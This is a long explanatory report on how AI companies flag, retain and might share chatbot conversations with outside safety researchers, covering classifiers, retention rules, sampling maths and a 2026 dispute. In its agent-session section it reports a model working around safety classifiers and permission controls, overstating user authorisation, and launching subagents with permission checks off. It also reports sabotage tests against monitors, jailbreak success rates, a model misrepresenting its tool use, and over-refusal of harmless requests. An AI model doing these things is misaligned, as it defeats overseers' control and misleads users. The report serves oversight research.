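# Keeping flagged AI conversations and sharing them with outside safety researchers

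## What a flagged interaction is and why outside researchers want to see it

Companies that offer AI chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), set rules on what people may use them for and run automated systems to detect breaches. A flagged interaction is an exchange that one of these systems, or a human reviewer, has marked as a possible breach. It may be a single prompt and response or a longer session. The company stores it, sometimes acts on it, and usually deletes it eventually. Hardly anyone outside the company sees it. Safety researchers want access because these records are direct evidence of what people try to do with AI models and how the models respond, but the records can also contain some of the most private things people write.

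### One request and the records it leaves

When someone asks a chatbot to write a firm email demanding an overdue payment, the provider's servers receive the text, along with an account identifier, a timestamp and often some information about the device and its location. A safety classifier, a separate model that scores text for signs of harm, may check the prompt. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure OpenAI Service describes classifiers that assign severity levels to prompts and responses. Another system then uses the scores to search for patterns of repeated misuse.

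The main model generates its answer. Many current models first produce working text, known as hidden reasoning or chain of thought, which outsiders generally can't see in raw form. The model may also make tool calls, such as searching the web or running code. A payment email probably needs none. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a longer task with tools, can depend on hundreds of tool calls in one job, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The record of an agent's work therefore looks more like a computer's activity log than a conversation.

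After a response, the user may ask for a second version or click a thumbs-down, and the provider can store that too. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group in Washington, lists data that can accompany the text: session identifiers, system versions, error logs, refusals, usage-policy breaches and details about the user.

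The data a company stores to detect misuse may include only some of this. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its "abuse monitoring logs" may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Anthropic keeps the text of a flagged chat and the classifier's scores for different lengths of time, so one can be deleted before the other. A full record would also show whether the company then blocked the response, sent a warning, passed the case to a human reviewer or banned the account.

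### Refused, flagged, missed and wrongly flagged

A refusal is the model declining all or part of a request, while a flag comes from the monitoring around the model. Neither one establishes whether anyone intended or suffered harm. As a result, people often confuse four groups of interactions.

Chatbots sometimes refuse a request even though nobody suspects the user of anything. In early 2024, researchers found that leading chatbots were giving out wrong polling places and voter-registration rules. Soon afterwards, Google stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections anywhere in the world. Gemini would then have refused a voter who asked where to vote.

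Other interactions are flagged, whether or not the model refuses. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, human reviewers examined it, and the company banned it for breaking the usage policy. The account belonged to the person who later carried out the killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) explained that the reviewers had not told the police because they had seen no "credible and imminent planning".

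Harmful interactions can also go unflagged. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a series of requests that each look like ordinary research but together may amount to an attempted cyberattack. A classifier that scores each request separately may flag none of them.

Nicholas used the request for the payment email as an example because the same words could serve a phishing scam or help someone through an awkward exchange with an associate about money. If a classifier flags the email and the associate does owe the money, the flag is the opposite error, a false positive.

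Researchers can use an archive of flagged interactions to count false positives, but not to measure how much harm the classifiers missed, because the missed conversations aren't in it. To estimate the misses, somebody also has to review a sample of unflagged traffic, which means reading the conversations of people who weren't under suspicion.

### What real logs can answer that tests cannot

Before releasing a model, companies test it with specially written prompts and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. These tests show what a model can do under such conditions but reveal little about how often those conditions arise in ordinary use. Nicholas called this missing knowledge the "use case information gap" and connected it to the standard definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its magnitude. Without usage data, people can only guess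 at the probability, and they can be wrong. For example, parents and teachers expected ChatGPT to bring a surge of cheating, but early research found that high-school students were cheating no more than before.

OpenAI has tested how well real conversations can predict a new model's behaviour. Its researchers took about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed the company to use their data for model improvement. They removed the old model's last answer from each conversation, had a newer model write a replacement, and graded the replacements for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. They used the results to forecast how often each behaviour would occur after release, then compared the forecasts with the actual rates. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000, the forecast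 would have been 15 or about 7. When a behaviour became much more or less common with the new model, these forecasts were more accurate than those from the difficult prompts OpenAI normally uses for launch decisions.

Outside researchers want to see flagged interactions partly because hand-built tests mostly cover failures somebody has already thought of. In "calculator hacking", for example, a model used its browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. Replaying real conversations would have exposed this habit before release. Another reason is that models can often recognise a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with close to 100% for conventional test sets.

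Random samples are likely to miss very rare harms unless the samples are very large. If a harm occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, a random sample of *n* conversations has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of containing at least one case, which reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*p*. For a harm that appears once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has roughly a 10% chance of containing a case, and a researcher would need about thirty million for a 95% chance. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and leaves those to red-teaming and other targeted work. The difficulty of sampling rare harms is the best argument for keeping flagged interactions in particular. Where classifiers screen all the traffic, the rare, severe cases they catch are in a comparatively small store.

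Logs also help researchers judge whether safeguards work. Google's block on election questions may have spared voters some falsehoods, or it may have cut people off from useful information. Nicholas argued that nobody could tell which without knowing how many people used Gemini for this and how. Logs can also show where safeguards block too little. In WildChat, a public dataset of conversations donated by users of a free chatbot, people who tried a publicly available jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded 70% of the time. Those conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and involve models now long out of date, so a current figure would require current logs.

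Harm that builds up slowly is harder still to catch in a test. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024. According to the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit that draws on the court filings, the chatbot became his confidant over the following months, mentioned suicide six times more often than he did and discouraged him from talking to his family. The group advised the family's lawyers, and the filings give one side of a lawsuit. Still, a change that takes months will not show in one session, and in this case the evidence came out only because the family searched for it and sued. Security teams have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) concedes that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions.

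To study such patterns, researchers need sessions from the same user to be linked, even if they never learn who the user is. But a longer linked history makes the user easier to identify. Even a complete history won't show what happened outside the conversations, such as whether the payment email went to a real debtor or what a distressed user did after closing the app.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, published by OpenAI, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) acknowledge that the most informative evidence is often available only to the laboratories. They tested whether public WildChat data could stand in for private data and found that it predicted real failure rates to within a factor of about three on average. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of failure most closely tied to agents than for the rest. Public chat data is therefore least reliable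 for agentic use, where a model can take the most actions.

### Four decisions and the people they affect

Someone has to decide what to record, how long to keep it, how to alter it before others read it, and who can see it. Each choice constrains the others. If a provider never stores the hidden reasoning, no access programme can supply it later. Removing account identifiers on the first day protects users but also prevents researchers from linking one user's sessions. A 30-day retention period rules out a study of changes over six months, however generous the access rules are.

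Users' main interest is privacy. They ask chatbots for medical advice, therapy and sexual conversation, and employees paste in source code and confidential business data. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared five providers and accepted that their promises not to sell user data are genuine, but found that users typically can't tell who may access their conversations. People who fear exposure may also stop asking for help that would have done them good.

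Business customers worry about their trade secrets and their clients' data, so some negotiate zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing them. Anthropic, however, requires business customers to accept 30 days of retention if they want to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI has been building a system meant to detect misuse across related requests without keeping the text.

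AI companies need records to enforce their rules, but they have reasons not to share those records. Outsiders who read the logs may learn that people use a product for ugly purposes or that it works less well than advertised. Competitors can also train their own models on the logs. In 2023 a group at Berkeley trained a chatbot on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and reported that it came close to the leading products of the day and cost $300 to train.

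Researchers want data they can trust and the freedom to publish what they find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that access to the most advanced systems still depends in practice on the developer's discretion. The study counts logs among the deeper, "outside-the-box" forms of access, alongside training data and source code. A few researchers have partnerships with AI companies, but the Center for Humane Technology describes these as one-off, time-limited, open mainly to people with inside contacts, and likely to make a researcher hesitate before publishing an unflattering result. A researcher who receives images of child sexual abuse in a batch of logs may also face serious legal liability.

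The public has an interest in safety and, since so many people use chatbots, in privacy too. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, the German broadcaster DW reported. O'Leary told the minister in a letter that the company would now refer the attacker's account under its revised criteria. O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary did not say how many other banned accounts had fallen just short of the old threshold, and outsiders cannot find out. Lawmakers also lack such information, and the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concluded that missing data had delayed action on harms that people were already experiencing.

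### The access proposals of 2024

The request for access developed in the summer of 2024, when three policy papers appeared within two months. At that time, according to Nicholas, no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) were mainly concerned that companies' terms of service prohibited much safety testing, so researchers who exposed a flaw risked a ban or a lawsuit. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter on the subject that March. Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to extend "bug bounties", which are payments for reporting flaws, from security holes to unsafe model behaviour, and to create a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for good-faith research. OpenAI had already widened its own protections after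 seeing an early draft of the safe-harbour proposal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*.

The memo also said that Congress should require AI platforms to share data with researchers. It described this proposal in much less detail, asking for "basic information" about the platforms and offering draft legal text only for the bounties. A safe harbour protects researchers who probe a model, but it doesn't let them see how other people use the model.

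Nicholas's August report for CDT suggested three ways to get that view. Users could donate their own chat histories, which settles consent but over-represents people who volunteer. Companies could publish statistics on use in sensitive areas such as health care, which poses little risk to privacy but lets them choose what to count. Or they could give researchers direct access to logs, the fullest source but also the most dangerous. Nicholas was unsure whether existing privacy techniques were good enough for direct access, and so asked companies to run pilots. The report excluded information about users, including their identifiers, because of the risk of re-identification. Without that information, harms that develop slowly would be hard to study except through donated histories.

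In the third paper, *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, which the Mozilla Foundation supported, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) were more suspicious of the companies. They reviewed six developers, found that none shared any information about usage trends, and described them as gatekeepers free to favour research that suited their priorities. Two of their eight recommendations concerned logs. One was to collect usage data from consenting users, for instance through a browser tool, partly so that researchers could check any data the companies later released. The other was to have an independent body vet researchers and authorise access. They thought this might need the force of law, because some developers were reluctant to work even with the UK's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

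The papers disagreed mainly over who should decide which researchers get access. Nicholas would have let companies vet applicants, provided that they published their criteria, involved neutral third parties and gave up any veto over publication. Harrington and Vermeulen did not want developers to make the final decision. None of the papers recommended how long companies should keep logs, or proposed that they preserve flagged interactions as a class. The CDT and Mozilla papers both suggested that Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to data from the largest online services, might one day apply to AI chatbots. ChatGPT came under Article 40 in August 2026.

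## How an interaction gets flagged and what the record should contain

An archive of flagged interactions holds only what a company's detection system selected, so its value to researchers depends on how that system works. At OpenAI and Anthropic, classifiers check each exchange as it happens. Other systems then look for patterns across sessions and accounts, users send in reports, and human reviewers read some of the results.

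### Checks while the model is answering

Running a large classifier over every message would take a lot of computing power, so both companies screen in two steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model compares the exchange with a list of threats and blocks high-risk responses. Two of the three GPT-5.6 models also have activation classifiers, which read the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. When these numbers indicate that harmful text may be coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether it may continue.

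*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design at Anthropic. A probe that uses little compute checks the model's activations in every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The system combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, to make a decision. The larger classifier evaluates the prompt and response together because testers had beaten an earlier version by disguising text so that each looked harmless on its own.

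A hit doesn't always lead to a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can instead steer the answer away from spam or malware by adding to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. In Claude Fable 5, a hit on a biology question triggers a "fallback", in which a less capable model answers.

### Patterns, reports and human review

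Some misuse is visible only across several requests. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that people also send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work.

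To find such patterns, Anthropic summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries for each account. It has used this method to monitor "computer use", in which Claude operates a computer on someone's behalf. Anthropic's staff review the users the system flags, and the company acts if staff confirm a violation. Its investigators also look for unusual spikes in an account's activity and compare internal data with outside reports on threats.

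Linking requests is harder when the customer is a business with its own users, because the AI company may see only the business's account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that such businesses label each request with a safety identifier, a scrambled code that stands for one user, but OpenAI doesn't require it. With the code, OpenAI can restrict one user without cutting off the others.

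Users and outsiders can also report violations, and OpenAI's staff may review flagged content, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). The company can warn users, stop them from sharing content, or limit or close their accounts, and it considers past violations. People who think it made a mistake can appeal by email.

Many flags probably never receive a human verdict, because human review is selective. When an account crosses OpenAI's risk threshold for biology or cybersecurity, it may go to a deeper automated review, and only in certain cases to a person. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read conversations retained from business customers who use its most capable models, and it records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

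### The error rates companies have published

OpenAI reported that its monitor for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of harmful cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. In both fields, checking prompts and responses together caught more than checking either alone. The test set combined difficult cases from real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples, so the monitor could catch a higher or lower share in ordinary use. OpenAI gave no false-positive rate with these figures, though it acknowledged that its stricter cyber safeguards could obstruct harmless users.

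Performance on a fixed test set is also weak evidence of how well safeguards will hold up against determined attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) found general ways around the GPT-5.6 cyber safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to close the gaps the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more like them.

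In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that their system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. These figures include both correct and mistaken flags, so the share of queries flagged by mistake could be lower but not higher.

Classifiers that flag few conversations on average can still flag many in specialised fields. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the predecessor system, wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions in one chemistry test and 26.05% in a harder one. Fable 5 had a similar problem after its launch in June 2026. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. But the testing company Vals AI got a different result when it tested Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions.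 *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports a score of 93.18% when an older Claude model answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The older model's correct answers account for the difference, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37% of the questions.

Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By September, Anthropic counted biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. But it counts a false positive only when a classifier fires on content outside its intended scope, and that scope includes research that could help either medicine or weapons. If the system blocks a vaccine researcher's question about a virus, Anthropic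 can count the block as correct even though the researcher meant no harm. Outside researchers would need to know this definition before comparing false-positive rates across companies.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, 0.1% of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 9,500 harmful conversations and 99,900 harmless ones.

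| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 99,900 | 109,400 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 9,890,100 | 9,890,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 8.7% of the flagged conversations are harmful. This share, called precision, equals *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of all conversations that are harmful, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. If harmful conversations were ten times rarer, the same classifier's precision would fall below 1%. A researcher who treated every flagged conversation as misuse would be wrong about most of them.

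The 500 misses are about 1 in 19,800 of the unflagged conversations, and nobody can work out their number from the archive. If there were instead 19,000 harmful conversations and the classifier caught only half, the archive would still hold 9,500 harmful conversations and almost as many harmless ones as before. The provider would have missed 9,500 cases instead of 500, and a researcher with access only to flagged records could not tell the difference.

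### Sampling what the classifier let through

The simplest way to choose unflagged conversations for review is at random. Estimating a share *p* to within a margin of error *e* at the usual 95% confidence level takes a sample of about *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*² conversations.

Reviewers could estimate the 8.7% precision to within one percentage point by reading about 3,000 flagged conversations. Estimating the number of misses takes much more reading because misses are so rare. To estimate the 500 misses to within 250 either way, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged conversations, which would take 5,000 hours at one minute each. They would expect to find about 15 misses. Narrowing the margin to 100 would require reading about 1.6 million conversations.

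Labelling errors also matter more in unflagged traffic. If a reviewer wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 10,000 as harmful, the sample of 300,000 would yield about 30 false discoveries alongside the 15 real ones, so someone would have to recheck every apparent miss.

A more efficient method uses the classifier's own scores. Conversations that scored just below the threshold are more likely to be misses, so the provider samples them more heavily and corrects for this afterwards. If conversation *i* had a probability *π*ᵢ of entering the sample, each miss that reviewers find counts as 1/*π*ᵢ misses. The estimated total is:

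*M* = Σ *y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one, and the sum runs over the sample. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which is correct on average as long as every conversation had some chance of selection and the provider recorded that chance.

Suppose that 450 of the 500 misses are among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations. Reviewers read 10,000 of these, chosen at random, and find about 45 misses. Each counts as ten, so the estimate is 450, give or take about 125. The reviewers also read 30,000 of the other 9.8 million conversations, which contain the remaining 50 misses. They will most likely find none, but that result would still be consistent with almost 1,000 misses in that group. Score-weighted sampling therefore gives a good estimate of the misses that scored just below the flagging threshold, but a much weaker estimate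 of those with very low scores, which would include any harmful conversations that were successfully disguised.

OpenAI already uses random samples to estimate how common some harms are. It replayed past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI cautioned that its automated labels might be imprecise for rare behaviours. The sample also leaves out everyone who doesn't let the company use their data for model improvement, and people who intend misuse may be more likely to withhold it.

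Some unflagged records are also stored for safety purposes. Under one of its arrangements for business customers, OpenAI may retain "flagged content and a sample of requests" for automated safety review. Researchers could use such a sample only if each record included the probability that it would be selected.

### The fields a record needs

The text of an exchange and a label such as "cyber misuse" can illustrate a problem, but researchers can't answer most of their questions with these alone. The table lists the fields a record needs and the questions researchers could not answer without them.

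| Field | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|
| Main model's version, and which model answered | Did a new release behave differently, or did a fallback model write the answer? |
| Classifier's version and the rules then in force | Did misuse change, or did the company change what it flags? |
| System prompt, with any steering instructions | Did the model act on its own, or follow the operator's instructions? |
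| Score and threshold | Was this a clear case, and would a different threshold have caught it? |
| Full session | Did the harm build up gradually, and what did the user do after a refusal? |
| Code linking one user's sessions | Did 1,000 flags come from 1,000 people or from one? |
| Action taken, and when | Did the user receive the harmful answer? |
| Reviewer's decision and reasons | Was the flag correct? |
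| Appeal and its outcome | Did the company correct a wrong decision? |
| Reason for keeping the record, and its selection probability | How common is this in all traffic? |

Anthropic's retraining of the biology classifier shows why the classifier version matters. A researcher who saw biology fallbacks fall by 85% in August but didn't know about the retraining might conclude that people had largely stopped asking about biology.

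The record should include the threshold along with the score for a similar reason. Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so the same request could pass with one model and trigger a flag with another, even though its risk was unchanged. A researcher who has the score can work out which flags a narrower margin would have avoided.

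The action taken can be invisible even to the user. At first, Fable 5 limited its help with some work on developing advanced AI models without telling users. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and switched to visible fallbacks, as the programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog. Before the change, someone reading only the conversation would have seen a poor answer and might have blamed the model's ability. Timing also matters, because Anthropic's system can block a request before the answer begins or partway through, when the user may already have read some of it.

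Researchers can check the classifier against reviewers' decisions, but reviewers make mistakes too. If two people independently judge some of the same cases, their disagreement rate gives an idea of how reliable the labels are. Appeals are a less representative check. Someone who lost an account they need for work has a strong reason to appeal, whereas someone who saw one blocked answer may just rephrase the question. The share of successful appeals is therefore not the classifier's error rate.

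The full session is the most useful field for many of these questions and also the riskiest for privacy. Some providers won't have it. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, a system for business customers, searches related requests for misuse. OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more, for instance to support an appeal. From those alone, researchers could count alerts but not check whether they were right.

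### Refusals without flags

A model can refuse a request because of its training, without a classifier flagging it. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Sol refused 3.6% of harmless prompts, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests without its full production safeguards, so they measure how often the model itself refuses. An archive of only flagged interactions could omit every refusal of this kind, including those that left someone without help they legitimately needed.

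In other unflagged refusals, the classifier missed a harmful request but the model declined it. If the model refused 400 of the 500 requests that the classifier missed in the worked example, at most 100 harmful answers reached users. Researchers would still want to see the refused attempts, since a user may have reworded the request and succeeded a few messages later.

A provider could cover both groups by having a model identify refusals in a random sample of all traffic and keeping those records, along with the probability that each was selected. It would also need to record whether the main model or a classifier caused each refusal, because retraining the classifier won't help if the main model is being too cautious.

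### Agent sessions

When an agent carries out a task, most of the evidence is in its actions. The record should contain each tool call, what the tool returned, the agent's permissions and what the user had authorised. Without the tool results, a researcher couldn't tell whether a harmful action began with the user's request or with instructions hidden in a web page the agent had read. The record should also cover any subagents, which are copies of the agent or other models that it starts to do part of the work.

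In OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-6 models could sabotage work undetected, monitors given the models' actions caught significantly more sabotage than monitors given only the hidden reasoning. When OpenAI gave the complete session to a monitor tailored to the test, the models almost never escaped detection. A provider that can't keep the whole record therefore has good reason to prioritize the actions.

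Permissions matter because an agent can misbehave while pursuing exactly what the user asked for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission controls during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it also started subagents with permission checks turned off. A record of the final output might show only that the task was finished.

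Agent records also need a severity rating. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Sol's behaviour on 50,319 internal coding tasks and had the results labelled for misaligned behaviour. Flags at the two lowest severity levels appeared in 14.8% of the tasks, and flags at level three or above appeared in only 42 tasks (0.083%). A single flag rate of about 15% would not show that almost all the flags were minor.

The unit of counting can change the reported rate just as much. Anthropic found its cases in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and one task may need hundreds. If each task took 300 completions and the cases occurred independently, a rate of 0.01% per completion would affect about 3% of tasks. To calculate both rates, researchers need an identifier that links every completion and subagent to its task, including tasks with no flags.

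## How long AI companies keep flagged interactions, and who holds them

Anthropic keeps the text of flagged conversations for up to two years, while OpenAI normally deletes its monitoring logs for business traffic within 30 days. Some business customers now hold the text themselves. During 2026, both AI companies built monitoring systems that scan conversations in the customer's own storage without giving their own staff access to them.

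### Current retention periods

Anthropic keeps the text of flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. These limits are the same for consumers (*How long do you store my data?*) and businesses (*How long do you store my organization's data?*). An automated flag is enough to start the longer retention period, so a classifier's mistake can keep a harmless conversation on file for two years.

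By default, OpenAI logs all traffic, flagged or not, for most features of its API, which businesses use to build its models into their own software. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, but can keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic makes similar exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its rules. Neither company sets a maximum on how long it can keep data under these exceptions.

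Many businesses use the same models through a cloud company, which may hold the records itself. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers Claude through its Bedrock service. For Anthropic's most capable models, AWS stores the retained text and doesn't share it with outside model developers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through Azure. If a customer has zero data retention (ZDR), Microsoft leaves prompts and responses out of its monitoring logs and human review.

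| Product | Ordinary prompts and responses | Flagged content and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | Deleted within 30 days after the user deletes the chat; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Claude for Work and Claude Enterprise | Deleted within 30 days after the customer deletes the chat | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
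| Anthropic API | Deleted within 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Anthropic API with ZDR | Not stored | Classifier results kept; text kept only to comply with the law or combat misuse |
| Anthropic's most capable models, for ZDR customers without an exemption | 30 days | Longer if flagged or if the law requires it |
| The same models on Amazon Bedrock, for customers with an exemption | Not stored until December 31, 2026, then up to 30 days | Amazon holds the text, not Anthropic |
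| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in monitoring logs | Longer if the law or protection from harm requires it |
| OpenAI API with ZDR | Not in monitoring logs | Images of suspected child sexual abuse kept for review |
| Azure OpenAI with ZDR | Not in monitoring logs | No human review |

Anthropic keeps some harmless conversations longer than flagged ones, because it retains data connected with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for five years. If a user gives a thumbs-down to an unjustified refusal, Anthropic may keep the record three years longer than the text of a flagged chat, even if no classifier flagged the conversation. These records could help researchers study refusals in unflagged conversations, although they over-represent users who give feedback.

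Zero data retention (ZDR) isn't available on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, as Axios reported. OpenAI's European privacy policy allows the company to monitor any content that people submit or exchange on its consumer services, in order to prevent misuse.

A business's choice of storage region can also affect what the logs contain. Customers who want OpenAI to store their data in Canada, Japan, India or most other regions outside the United States need its approval for zero data retention (ZDR) or "Modified Abuse Monitoring", both of which keep prompts and responses out of the monitoring logs. In Europe, they can instead choose one of two arrangements that let OpenAI retain some content for safety purposes. If OpenAI opened its API logs to researchers, they would find less text from customers who had chosen these regions.

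### What zero data retention covers

Customers must apply for zero data retention (ZDR), and the AI company decides whether to approve them. Classifiers still check approved customers' requests, and Anthropic keeps the results to enforce its rules. Anthropic can therefore know that an account triggered a classifier without having the text needed to check whether the classifier was right.

Some OpenAI products are ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR). If a business uses OpenAI's dedicated interface for agents, OpenAI stores monitoring logs for 30 days and the agent's saved data until the business deletes it. A business that wants ZDR can build its agent through the Responses API instead. Stored files and fine-tuning (further training a model on a customer's own examples) are also ineligible.

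ZDR also doesn't stop customers from keeping copies. Microsoft warns that a customer's own application may still log prompts or store chat histories. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) advises buyers to ask what happens to metadata and safety signals, and which countries' authorities could reach the servers.

OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from a particular customer for particular models if it gives written notice, and apply one of two alternatives instead. Under "Safety Retention", which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. Under "Private Retention", it stores content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no one may review it unless the law requires human review. Safety Retention would give researchers better evidence, because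 staff can check whether the flags were correct. But it would cover only customers OpenAI had singled out because of a severe risk, so researchers couldn't treat them as typical.

### Why detection needs a window of time

A company might want to look at several requests together to detect the use of a stolen password or API key. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that the thief's requests can each look ordinary, and the theft becomes apparent only when the account's behaviour changes. Espionage and data extortion can also stretch over many sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic reported in September, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials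 from one session to the next.

The user may also be innocent. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop. A monitor that saw only the later action might find nothing wrong with it, because the instruction to stop came earlier.

A longer window reduces how often an attacker can make related requests without being detected. In a simple model, a system raises an alert when it finds *k* related requests within *W* days, so an attacker can avoid the alert by making no more than *k* − 1 in any period of *W* days. If *k* is 5 and *W* is 30, the attacker can make one request every eight days, or about 46 a year. With a two-year window, the attacker could make only four in any two years.

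Keeping data for 30 days should be enough to catch an automated attack that takes hundreds of steps, if the monitor recognises the steps as related, because such an attack can't proceed slowly enough to escape that window. A longer window helps mainly against people who prepare slowly. Anthropic has said it needs data for a "meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security pointed out that the company hasn't argued for 30 days in particular.

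The system doesn't necessarily need to store the text for the whole window. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at the consultancy Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information, but that security teams have long worked with indicators derived from data. For example, a provider could keep a score and a topic label for each request and delete the text. This reveals less about the user, but the provider has to decide in advance what to keep. If investigators later discover a new kind of attack, the old scores and labels may not contain what they need to find earlier cases.

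### The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any later models that it considered similarly capable. The rule affected businesses that had zero data retention (ZDR), including those that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They could turn on retention for one workspace and keep ZDR in the others, but they couldn't use the new models without retention. Nothing changed for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored.

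According to AWS, the Bedrock setting "provider_data_share" allows Amazon to retain a customer's data and share it with the model's developer. Some customers enabled it for their whole account to use two new models. Three days after the models launched, AWS revoked access to both at Anthropic's request because of a US export control directive. InfoQ (2026) advised customers who had enabled sharing to restore the zero-retention default, since they might otherwise have given up a protection for models they could no longer use.

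Banks, hospitals and law firms had a more lasting problem, because adding Anthropic as another company that stored their data meant notifying their clients, changing contracts and satisfying internal rules on sensitive material. Many of these customers understood the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Willing reported that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of them.

The rule also hindered outside research. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the questions. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, published by DeepLearning.AI, describes this as a drawback of the policy. Researchers who evaluate models are also customers, so a retention rule that helps others study misuse can stop them from testing the model.

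In an August risk report, Anthropic defended the rule as essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. It expected the rule to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules.

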